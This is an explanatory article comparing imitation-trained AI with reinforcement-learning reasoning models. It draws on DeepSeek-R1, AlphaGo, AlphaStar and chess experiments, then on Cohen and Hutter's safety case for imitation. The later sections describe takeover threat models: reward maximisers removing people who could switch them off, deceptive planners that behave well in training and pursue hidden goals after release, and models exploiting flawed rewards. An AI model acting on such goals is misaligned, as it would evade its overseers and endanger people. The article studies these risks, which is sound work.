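# Can AI systems trained only to imitate humans compete with reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning?

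## What a developer gives up by training only on imitation

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, begin their training by imitation. They learn to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then usually give the models problems and reward correct answers. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward. Training is outcome-based when the reward depends only on whether a person or a program judges the final result a success.

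A developer who trains a model only to predict or copy human behaviour gives up reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computation when the model is used. Much of this progress has come from reasoning models. Some safety researchers still find imitation attractive. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), expect an imitator to "mostly only act in the way the mentor would".

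### One programming problem, three stages of training

A competitive programming problem illustrates the difference. A program receives a string of lowercase letters and a whole number k, and must count the "complete" substrings. A substring, meaning any unbroken run of letters, is complete if each letter in it occurs exactly k times and neighbouring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. For the string "igigee" and k = 2, the complete substrings are "igig", "ee" and the whole string, so the answer is 3.

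Checking every substring works for short inputs, but the input can be 100,000 letters long and contain about five billion substrings, too many to check in time. A faster solution cuts the string wherever two neighbouring letters are too far apart. Then, for each possible number m of distinct letters from 1 to 26, it slides a window of length m × k along each piece and keeps a running count of the letters inside. That leaves at most 2.6 million windows to check.

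*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem as the sample in a prompt for writing test cases. The paper describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a reasoning model and covers all three stages of training in unusual detail.

In pretraining, the model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the token that actually follows more likely. DeepSeek's run covered 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. The resulting base model, given the substring problem, continues the page the way such pages tend to continue. The continuation could be the fast solution, the slow one, a half-right attempt from a forum, or the statement of another problem, because pretraining scores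 only how well the model predicts the text, not whether the code runs. Guo and colleagues found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the text was not purely human.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good answers and train the base model to copy the answers. For the substring problem, an experienced programmer might write a short explanation and then the sliding-window program, and training would raise the probability of each token in that answer. The model is still learning to predict the next token of existing text, but after enough examples it answers questions instead of continuing web pages, and it tends to give good solutions.

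Both stages are therefore imitation learning, which the textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* defines as observing an expert's actions and replicating them. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, engineers might record what a car's cameras saw and what the driver did, then train a model to predict the driver's action from the camera feed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that next-token prediction is a form of behavioural cloning in which the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise describes pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as mostly imitation.

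How well a model can perform through imitation depends on its examples. Guo and colleagues complain that human answers often omit reflection and checking. For example, a programmer who tried a slow approach, noticed the input limit and abandoned it will usually publish only the final program. Developers can also use another model's answers as examples, which is called distillation. A model that copies a reasoning model picks up abilities that its teacher gained from outcome-based training, so it no longer imitates only people.

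In outcome-based training, a test replaces the example answer. DeepSeek had its model attempt each question 16 times. For coding questions, software ran the attempts against hidden test cases that checked both correctness and speed. Good tests take work to build. For a collection of more than 7,600 competition problems used elsewhere in the project, the team had a model write programs that generate large and awkward inputs. For the substring problem, these include long strings of a single repeated letter. The team then used known correct solutions to weed out faulty test cases, and kept the cases that caught known wrong solutions.

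Suppose an attempt earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any, and that 2 of the 16 pass. DeepSeek's algorithm gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 2 of 16 attempts at a question pass, and passing earns a reward of 1 and failing 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing attempt roughly +2.65 and each failing one −0.38. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, without using any human answer. Over many questions, whatever the successful attempts have in common becomes more frequent, such as working out how large the input can be before writing any code. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing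 from the question, so the base model still has to produce some successful attempts.

The algorithm also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which at the start is the base model, trained to imitate human text. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the newest version of the model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so the penalty slowed the drift from the base model but did not prevent it.

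One version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning because the team suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during outcome-based training. The model had not been trained on curated example answers when it scored 15.6%, so the rise probably overstates what outcome-based training adds to a model already well tuned to imitate humans. The model's reasoning also became less like human writing, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. When the team added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

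Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses no tests. Developers instead reward the responses that people prefer. An imitation-only system does without this too, since a preference score is also a reward for results.

### Why imitation might stop at human level

The case for a limit starts from the mathematics of prediction. Write q for the probabilities with which people produce each possible continuation of a text, and p for the model's probabilities. The model's average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

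average loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) measures how unpredictable people are, and the model cannot change it. KL(q‖p) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones, and is zero only when the two match. The best possible imitator therefore produces every answer as often as people do.

If one in twenty of the people a model imitates would solve the substring problem, a perfect imitator solves it one time in twenty. A bigger network or more of the same data would not raise that rate, because training would treat any increase as a prediction error. The textbook chapter calls this "underachieving", since a clone that has found patterns its demonstrator missed ignores them to match the demonstrator's behavior. Training only on experts raises the rate to that of the experts, but it doesn't help with a problem that no human can solve, because there are no human solutions to imitate.

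Some researchers claim that imitation imposes a human-level bound, meaning that a system trained only to imitate humans will not do what no human could do. Guo and colleagues make a strong version of this claim, that copying human reasoning leaves performance "inherently capped" by the examples. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the slightly more cautious claim that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the people imitated.

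Outcome-based training removes the limit because a perfect score means passing the tests every time. A program built on an idea that no programmer has ever had earns full reward if it works. Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people wherever software can reliably check the answer. They are less confident about tasks such as writing, where a reliable check is hard to build and a model may learn to exploit flaws in its reward. That risk is one of the main reasons safety researchers like imitation, since a demonstration shows the intended behaviour directly, while a reward can reinforce results its designers did not intend.

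Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, disputes this bound in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023). He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it from left to right sees the product first and must factor it to predict what comes next. No human can do this when the primes are large. Predicting a text can therefore take more ability than writing it, and training keeps pushing a model to improve even after it matches the people who wrote its training text.

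A reply in the same discussion grants that some predictions require superhuman powers but points out that we can infer little from this about what a particular model will learn. Both points seem right. Yudkowsky's example shows that the bound is not a general law, because a perfect predictor of that page would factor numbers that no person could. But he also says that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, will obviously not manage this for large primes. It is still an empirical question how much ability beyond the human level real models gain from prediction, and whether anyone can get it out of them. Imitators may also fall well short of the people they copy. A clone that makes an early mistake can land in a situation its demonstrators never met, and its errors then multiply. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* attributes this to imperfect learning, not to a fundamental flaw in next-token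 prediction.

Even where the bound holds, it limits only what a system can do in one attempt, not how fast the system works or how many copies of it run. Suppose an imitator solves the substring problem one time in twenty. If a developer collects 16 independent attempts and runs the tests on each, the chance that at least one passes is 56%. With 100 attempts, it is above 99%. The system remains imitation-only because the tests are used to select among finished answers, not to train it. More attempts don't help if the chance of success is zero, though copies that divide up a task and consult one another might still get further than one copy alone.

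### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) offers useful terms for discussing whether an imitation-only system would be good enough to use. Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged each proposal on whether it would be safe and whether it could compete, and divided competitiveness into two parts.

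Training competitiveness means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger insisted on both because safety alone is easy to get. A developer could be perfectly safe by building nothing, but that would do nothing to reduce the danger from what others build.

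Skipping reinforcement learning can make a system cheaper to train. Hubinger expected reinforcement learning in complicated environments to cost much more than plain language modelling. But a developer who tries to compensate with more expert examples needs people to write them, and Guo and colleagues list the smaller need for human labelling as an advantage of reinforcement learning. Where software can check the answers, imitation may take more labour.

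Performance competitiveness is the harder test. In 2020 Hubinger thought that imitating human language, combined with methods for learning efficiently from limited data, would probably compete on "highly-cognitive" tasks such as general decision-making, but not on fine motor control. Hubinger considered it an open question whether powerful AI needs reinforcement learning. If it does, language models won't be competitive just because they are cheaper.

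The cost of choosing the safer system is usually called the alignment tax. The entry *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much early writing on AI safety appeared, defines it as the extra cost of making sure that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. This can include developers' time, additional computing power or lost performance, as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where the safer system loses nothing and no one has a reason to build the unaligned one, to a maximum where the system loses all of its performance when it is made safe.

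Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's 2017 page *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* had already expressed the idea in terms of time. Readers could vote on its proposition that a careful project will take at least 50% longer than one that cuts every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. A two-year project would then take at least three years, and a ten-year project at least twelve. Yudkowsky offered these figures as a conjecture.

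The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* describes two broad responses to such a tax, which are to persuade developers to accept it or to make it smaller. Persuasion may fail because a tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable", according to a 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, quoted in Wiktionary.

A developer that trains only on imitation will probably lose mainly in performance. Researchers can express this capability gap, the difference between what the imitator and a reasoning model can do, in benchmark scores, training compute or months of progress. How large is the gap, and which developers, if any, would accept it while their rivals keep using reinforcement learning?

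## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared in Go, StarCraft and chess

Board games and video games give the cleanest measure of the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning. A developer can train one network to copy human moves, train another to win, and let the two play each other. The rules decide the winner, so the benchmark is hard to dispute. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, made this comparison in three projects between 2016 and 2019.

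### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board.

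AlphaGo's training began with imitation. A 13-layer network learned to predict human experts' moves from 30 million positions recorded on an online Go server. On positions held back from training, it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

The team then trained a copy of this network by reinforcement learning, playing it against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The copy earned +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended. It won more than 80% of its games against the original network, with both choosing moves without looking ahead. On the paper's rating scale, a 79% win rate corresponds to a 230-point lead, or roughly one amateur rank. Outcome-based training therefore made the same network a little more than one rank stronger, a clear but modest gain.

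The reinforcement-trained network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Earlier networks trained only by imitation had won 11%. But they imitated human play less well than AlphaGo's own imitation-trained network, so reinforcement learning does not explain the whole difference.

The complete AlphaGo program also searched ahead, playing out promising continuations before it chose a move. The imitation network was more useful than the reinforcement-trained one for suggesting moves to examine. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because "humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A network that had learned from the reinforcement-trained player's games was better at judging who was ahead in a position. The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui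 5–0 used both this network and the imitation network.

A year later DeepMind trained a version of AlphaGo without human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan, 2017) introduced this program, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and began with random play. At each turn the program used its network to guide a search, which usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. After the game, the network was trained to predict the search's moves and the winner. The improved network then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that after three days AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0.

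That score is weak evidence about imitation, because the older AlphaGo had also used reinforcement learning. Better evidence comes from a second experiment in the same project, in which the researchers trained a network of the same design on human expert moves. This network predicted human moves more accurately than the self-play network but lost to it. So past some point, winning more often requires moves that people don't make. DeepMind (2017) credited the result to a method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

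Part of AlphaGo Zero's training resembles imitation because the network learns to copy moves, but those moves come from its own search, which is stronger than the network alone. The results of finished games also keep correcting its evaluations of positions. Copying human games offers no such source of improvement.

StarCraft II is a harder test in some ways, because players manage an economy and an army at the same time and in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned from recordings of human games, and this imitation-only version ranked above about 84% of human players. AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning in a "league" of agents that kept developing strategies and counter-strategies against one another. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), the final agent ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players and reached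 Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) presents it as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without any restrictions on the game.

About 16 players in 100 were better than the agent trained only by imitation, and 2 in 1,000 were better than the final agent. Imitation had produced a good player, but nowhere near the best. AlphaStar is a less pure case of reinforcement learning than AlphaGo Zero, because it learned from human games as well as games between agents during that stage. The result therefore favours adding outcome-based training to imitation, but it doesn't show that a developer could have skipped imitation.

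### What better imitation adds to reinforcement learning

These projects compared finished players. Reinforcement learning on language models nearly always starts from a model that has already learned to imitate, so their developers face a different question: how much the quality of that starting model affects the final one. If reinforcement learning added little to a good enough imitator, developers would lose less performance by stopping at imitation as models grew.

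Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this in chess, where they could afford to train many models from scratch and check every move. They reproduced the three stages of language-model training:

- **Pretraining.** They wrote each move as four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as check. They collected 54 billion tokens of fast games that people had played in 2022 on Lichess, a free chess site. Models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), learned to predict the next token.
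- **Supervised fine-tuning.** For each chess puzzle, a pretrained model proposed several ways the game might continue. The researchers merged continuations that shared opening moves into a tree and wrote it out as one sequence. This was the "reasoning", and it consisted entirely of chess moves. The models then learned to write such a sequence and follow it with the puzzle's solution.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A model earned 1 if every move it played matched the known solution and 0 if any move did not. The algorithm was the one DeepSeek used, which compares each attempt with others at the same problem.

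The fine-tuned models are nearly imitation-only systems. Their reasoning came from models trained on human games, but the final answers came from a puzzle's answer key, which may be better than what a typical player would find.

The team tested the models on 1,480 puzzles in five bands of difficulty, and left the hardest band out of its overall scores because the models rarely solved any of it. The main measure was how often a model solved a puzzle in one attempt. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the results fitted a simple law:

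R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the one-attempt score after reinforcement learning. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human games outside its training data. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the computation used for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of computation, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The function f gives the score when C equals C_ref, and g gives the number of points each tenfold increase in C adds.

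As a hypothetical example, suppose one model has f = 50% and g = 8 points. With a tenth of the reference computation, it would score 42%. A second model trained on many more games might have f = 60% and g = 10 points, so it would score 50% with the same tenth. The better imitator starts ahead and gains more from each tenfold increase in computation.

Both parts of the law fit the measurements well. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the later score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning increased. The slope g correlated with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens at 0.84, and model size had a smaller effect. But Shen and colleagues fitted the law on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, where scores still had room to rise, and it failed on easy puzzles once strong models approached the maximum score.

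This is discouraging for a developer who hopes to make up for a lack of reinforcement learning with better pretraining. A rival can apply reinforcement learning to the same improved base model, and will gain more from it because the base model is better. In the range the study covers, better imitation improves both systems but doesn't close the gap between them.

When total computation is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning does little for a weak model. As total computation grows, the best share for reinforcement learning rises. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32% along the best-performing path. Under the fitted law, the ideal share is about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one.

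An imitator does much better if it gets several tries. Shen and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts solved the puzzle, and by that measure reinforcement learning improved the larger models very little. Sometimes it made them slightly worse, and more pretraining was often a better use of computation. This fits the earlier substring example and AlphaGo, whose search worked better with the imitator's wider range of suggestions. A developer with a fast, reliable checker and computation to spare when the model is used would lose less by skipping reinforcement learning than expected from the one-attempt scores.

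One possible explanation for the gap between the two measures is that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model already prefers, making likely answers nearly certain. Shen and colleagues tested a precise version of this, in which each move's new probability is its old probability raised to some power and rescaled, and found that it described the changes only moderately well. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning did mostly strengthen correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes made a wrong favourite even more dominant. These opposite effects help explain why the 16-attempt measure improved so little.

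So reinforcement learning found moves that the imitator would almost never have played. But the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can produce a move that the imitator gave zero probability. It also doesn't test the human-level bound, since the researchers weren't trying to build a strong chess player. Even after reinforcement learning, the models struggled with lines longer than five moves. They learned to consider more and better candidate moves, but hardly looked further ahead.

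The study ends with a test in mathematics. The team trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages, and saved 14 versions along the way. They fine-tuned each version on worked solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 24,900 problems. Again, versions that predicted text better scored higher after reinforcement learning, and longer pretraining made the gains come faster. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to chess, but the test used one small model size and one subject. It doesn't show whether the same law holds for models thousands of times larger.

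### Copying a player and copying how it improves

None of this rules out a cleverer form of imitation. People learn, so a good enough imitation of a person might learn too, and could then go beyond anything in its examples without receiving a reward.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this won't work, and in a forum debate he used AlphaZero to explain why. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess as well as Go through self-play. Byrnes agreed that copying a finished version of it is easy. Evidence from chess supports him. Networks trained on billions of examples have learned to approximate how Stockfish, a leading chess engine, evaluates positions, though they fall somewhat short of the original. But Byrnes doubts that anyone can copy the process by which AlphaZero improves.

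Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which AlphaZero trains by self-play until it reaches a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster strength, and then stops. A general-purpose network is trained on data from every stage of that development, from beginner to 2500, and then has to continue the progression on its own, with no further training and no self-play. Byrnes felt "very strongly" that the network could not reach 3500. Under the usual rating formula, a 1,000-point advantage means an expected score of about 99.7%, so the network would have to become far stronger than any player in its training data.

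Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that Byrnes was overestimating the difficulty of search. He argued that a language model could write a Go position, with an estimate of the value of each point, in a few hundred tokens. Its working text could hold about 200 positions, enough to consider 14 promising moves and 14 answers to each. The model could then correct its estimate of the original position, learn from the correction and move on to the next position. Over many games, this process would achieve what AlphaZero does, with no separate search program.

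Byrnes had little objection to Gwern's scheme, because it updates the model as it plays. He objected to the idea that imitation alone could supply the updates. The safety proposal's author first called Byrnes's claim about reaching 3500 "certainly false", then said that a future imitation learner could do it if it had access to the game and played about as many games as AlphaZero does. That seems to concede most of Byrnes's point, because a system that improves by playing millions of games and seeing who wins is learning from outcomes, even if it picked up the method by imitation.

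Adding open-ended learning to an imitator may give it the capability it lacked, but may also remove the safety that was the reason for choosing imitation. Byrnes gave the example of an agent that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps improving by reinforcement learning on the score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

Byrnes developed the argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). A language model's weights, the values that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can respond to new text, but Byrnes doubts that it can build up understanding the way a person does over weeks. He imagined an experiment, which nobody has run, where a model is trained on text with all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed. He predicts that the model still couldn't extend the subject if it were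 given the textbooks, because each new concept depends on others that it has never absorbed.

Commenters raised two good objections. The first is that the model can write notes to itself, and a clear explanation written at one step may make the next step easier, so the model need not rebuild its understanding from nothing each time. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook. The second is that the argument, if it works, applies to current language models because of their design, whether they learn by imitation or by reinforcement learning. This seems right, because fixed weights don't put an imitation-only system at a disadvantage if its rivals have fixed weights too. The systems differ in how they got their weights before release.

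One commenter offered a possible counterexample, an experiment in which a model learned by imitating the whole learning history of a reinforcement-trained agent. The model then improved faster than the agent had. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend spend an hour working out how to beat the final enemy in a video game and then beating it in five minutes. The viewer has learned the friend's solution but may have learned nothing about how to find solutions. The commenter accepted that the experiment's chart didn't show the model surpassing the best play it had seen. Byrnes suggested that a better test would be to cut off the recorded history while the agent was still improving and see whether the model improved beyond that point.

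Byrnes also claims more broadly that powerful AI will need reinforcement learning or something equivalent to it. To support this, he invented a version of chess in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, and challenged readers to build a superhuman player without reinforcement learning. One reader replied that an engine from before 2017 could probably do it with a small change to its rules, since it works by brute search. Byrnes accepted this and suggested that Go would have been a better example. Reinforcement learning is therefore only one of several ways to exceed human ability, but the chess example is not evidence that imitation is another, because a search engine doesn't imitate people.

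### What games have that paid work usually lacks

Byrnes's more practical example is an AI that thinks of an original business, founds it and builds it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue. If the idea is new, there are no demonstrations to imitate. But reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaGo would struggle too, because the task lacks two features that games have.

The first is exact scoring. Every game of Go ends with a clear winner, and a chess puzzle has one accepted solution. A founder's signals are a funding round, a good hire or a rise in sales, which arrive over months and may owe as much to luck as to judgement. Another participant in the debate admitted that even a full record of a founder's thoughts and actions, scored by these signals, wouldn't provide enough training data by itself.

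The second is easy self-play. AlphaGo Zero could generate as many games as its computers allowed, always against an opponent of its own strength. To practise founding companies this way, a system would need a realistic simulation of employees, customers and competitors, which nobody has. Reinforcement learning from scratch is impractical even for ordinary language tasks. As Shen and colleagues note, there are so many possible things to write that a randomly initialised model would almost never produce a correct answer to reinforce.

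The lopsided scores in games are therefore a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning helps in most jobs. Its advantage should be largest in work that resembles a game, such as programming with tests or mathematics with known answers. It should be smaller in work such as advising a client, where experts disagree about what a good result is and each trial takes a person's time.

Games also exaggerate small differences in skill. A slightly better Go player wins most games, and the loser gets nothing. A bookkeeping assistant that makes somewhat more mistakes than its competitor can still be worth paying for, especially if it is cheaper or easier to trust. Small differences matter more in trading and computer security, where the weaker system competes directly against the stronger one.

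## Cohen and Hutter's case for training only by imitation

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind have done the most to work out what a developer could gain by giving up outcome-based training. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction, but that advanced reinforcement learners might well.

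### Why a good imitator would not take over

Cohen and Hutter argue that the better a system is trained to imitate people, the less likely it is to take total control of humanity and then accept human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people.

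Cohen thinks better training has the opposite effect on a reinforcement learner. In a September 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy's podcast, he argued that advanced reinforcement learners will be very good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising reward means removing anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch the system off.

The historical premise is the weakest part of the case for imitation. Nobody has taken control of humanity partly because nobody could, so we can learn little from history about what a person, or a good copy of one, would do with far more power. The premise therefore supports the case only if the imitator stays near human ability. The assumption that most people wouldn't want everyone dead seems safer.

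Cohen and Hutter rely on that bound when they discuss an imitator prompted with the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. The imitator should continue the story as a human author would. Human authors can describe a machine conquering a fictional world, but they can't write a plan that would work in reality. This argument is convincing for one imitated author but less so for a million fast copies working together, because groups of people have seized whole countries, which no individual could do alone.

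Yudkowsky has argued that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. In the interview Cohen agreed that an imitator might need superhuman ability inside the network, but he expected most of it to be wasted. A person may write an essay without much thought, while the imitator does an enormous calculation to get each word's probability slightly closer to the truth, and its essay is still about as good as the person's. Cohen added that somebody might retrain such a system on another objective and bring out the hidden ability. An imitation-only system is therefore safe only as long as nobody gives it outcome-based training.

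Most of the paper answers a different objection, that a planner could form inside the predictor and pursue its own goals. The argument is that predicting people well requires choosing what to pay attention to, and those choices serve a goal. Since control over resources helps with most goals, the part of the network that makes the choices might try to take over the world. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2008. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a more cunning planner, which predicts people accurately during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal after release.

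Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner needs a model of what its choices lead to, and that two such models would fit everything it has observed. In the simpler model, a choice affects a computation, the computation produces a prediction, and nothing further matters. In the more complicated one, a choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, and the effects spread from there. The planner needs a lot of information about Earth to predict people, but it has never observed its own choices changing anything there. Linking its choices to Earth would therefore make the model more complex without improving its predictions. The planner should end up using the simpler model, which gives it no reason to seize anything.

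Cohen and Hutter give a second reply to the concern about a planner that waits to act. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve the output of whatever part of the network imitates people, and they remark that "a rock could do that". Training should therefore gradually remove the planner or repurpose its parameters. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

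Both replies seem plausible, but they are arguments about what would be simplest to learn in training, and the paper doesn't test them by experiment. A language model's training data also includes a lot of text about how companies train and release language models, which could make the link between the model's own outputs and the outside world easier to learn than the first reply assumes.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

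The argument so far assumes good imitation, but a real imitator's early mistakes can lead to more mistakes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator with mathematical guarantees against this.

Earlier guarantees assumed that the environment restarts, as if a learner driver got a new car after every crash. But a sales representative can't restart a relationship with a client. Cohen and colleagues drop the assumption by never ending the training. A human demonstrator stays available, and the imitator works as follows:

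1. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator. Each model π has a starting weight w(π), and the weights add up to 1.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose the small number α in advance, and a smaller α keeps more models.
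4. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose an imitator is learning from a clerk how to handle refund requests, with α = 0.1 and three models weighted 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. It drops the third model, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total weight. For an ordinary request, the first model gives a 90% chance that the clerk approves and the second gives 70%. The imitator then has a 70% chance of approving, a 10% chance of refusing and a 20% chance of asking the clerk. For a strange request, the two remaining models give approval chances of 95% and 10%. The imitator then has a 10% chance of approving, a 5% chance of refusing and an 85% chance of asking the clerk.

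The imitator uses the lowest probability that any model it keeps gives to an action. If the correct model is among those, the imitator never takes an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would, and never takes one the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of always keeping the correct model is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the correct model's starting weight. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, that is at least 99%.

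An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and perfectly useless, so the first theorem limits the asking:

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Here θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, |A| is the number of possible actions, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The expected sum of the cubed probabilities over all steps is finite, so the imitator's questions become rarer over time, though it may never stop asking altogether.

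The main safety theorem concerns any bad event B that could happen in the first t steps. Write P(B) for its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. The probability that B happens with the imitator in charge, while the correct model stays among those it keeps, is at most

t²s / [log(t²s / 27P(B)) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s / 27P(B))^⅓)]³

This limit shrinks towards zero as P(B) does, so an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person acting is also unlikely with the imitator acting. The theorem also assumes that the world reacts to an action the same way whoever chose it.

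However, the limit shrinks very slowly. With two possible actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. Over 1,000 steps, the limit falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is less than one in a number with about seven million digits. The theorem shows that imitation can preserve safety in a world that never restarts, but it doesn't give engineers a usable safety margin.

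In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than the theorems guarantee. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three clients. Each client had four preferences, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, and each preference took one of three strengths, which gives about half a million possible models of the agent. Clients quit if their recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help at about 4% of the steps where it had to recommend a restaurant.

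Scaling this method up would take far too much computation, because it would have to track every program that might plausibly describe a person. In 2024, Cohen and his co-authors wrote that no leading language model had been trained this way. The theorems also require the correct model to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic for many real demonstrators, and choosing α well requires guessing that model's starting weight.

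Asking a human questions can also slow the imitator down. It would fit in easily at a refund desk, which already passes hard cases to a supervisor. But a programming assistant that takes thousands of small steps an hour would keep stopping to wait for answers while a rival's assistant continued working.

### Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator

A developer might combine the two methods by starting with an imitator, using reinforcement learning to make it more capable, and penalising it for straying too far from its original behaviour. The drift penalty in DeepSeek's algorithm is a loose version of this approach. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty gives much weaker protection than it appears to.

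The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the same quantity that measured the distance between a model and human text in the formula for prediction loss. Here it measures how far the trained system, π, has moved from the imitator it started as, β:

KL(π‖β) = sum over all actions a of π(a) × log(π(a)/β(a))

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is infinite if π can take an action that has zero probability under β. The divergences of the individual steps add up over a conversation, and a developer can cap the total.

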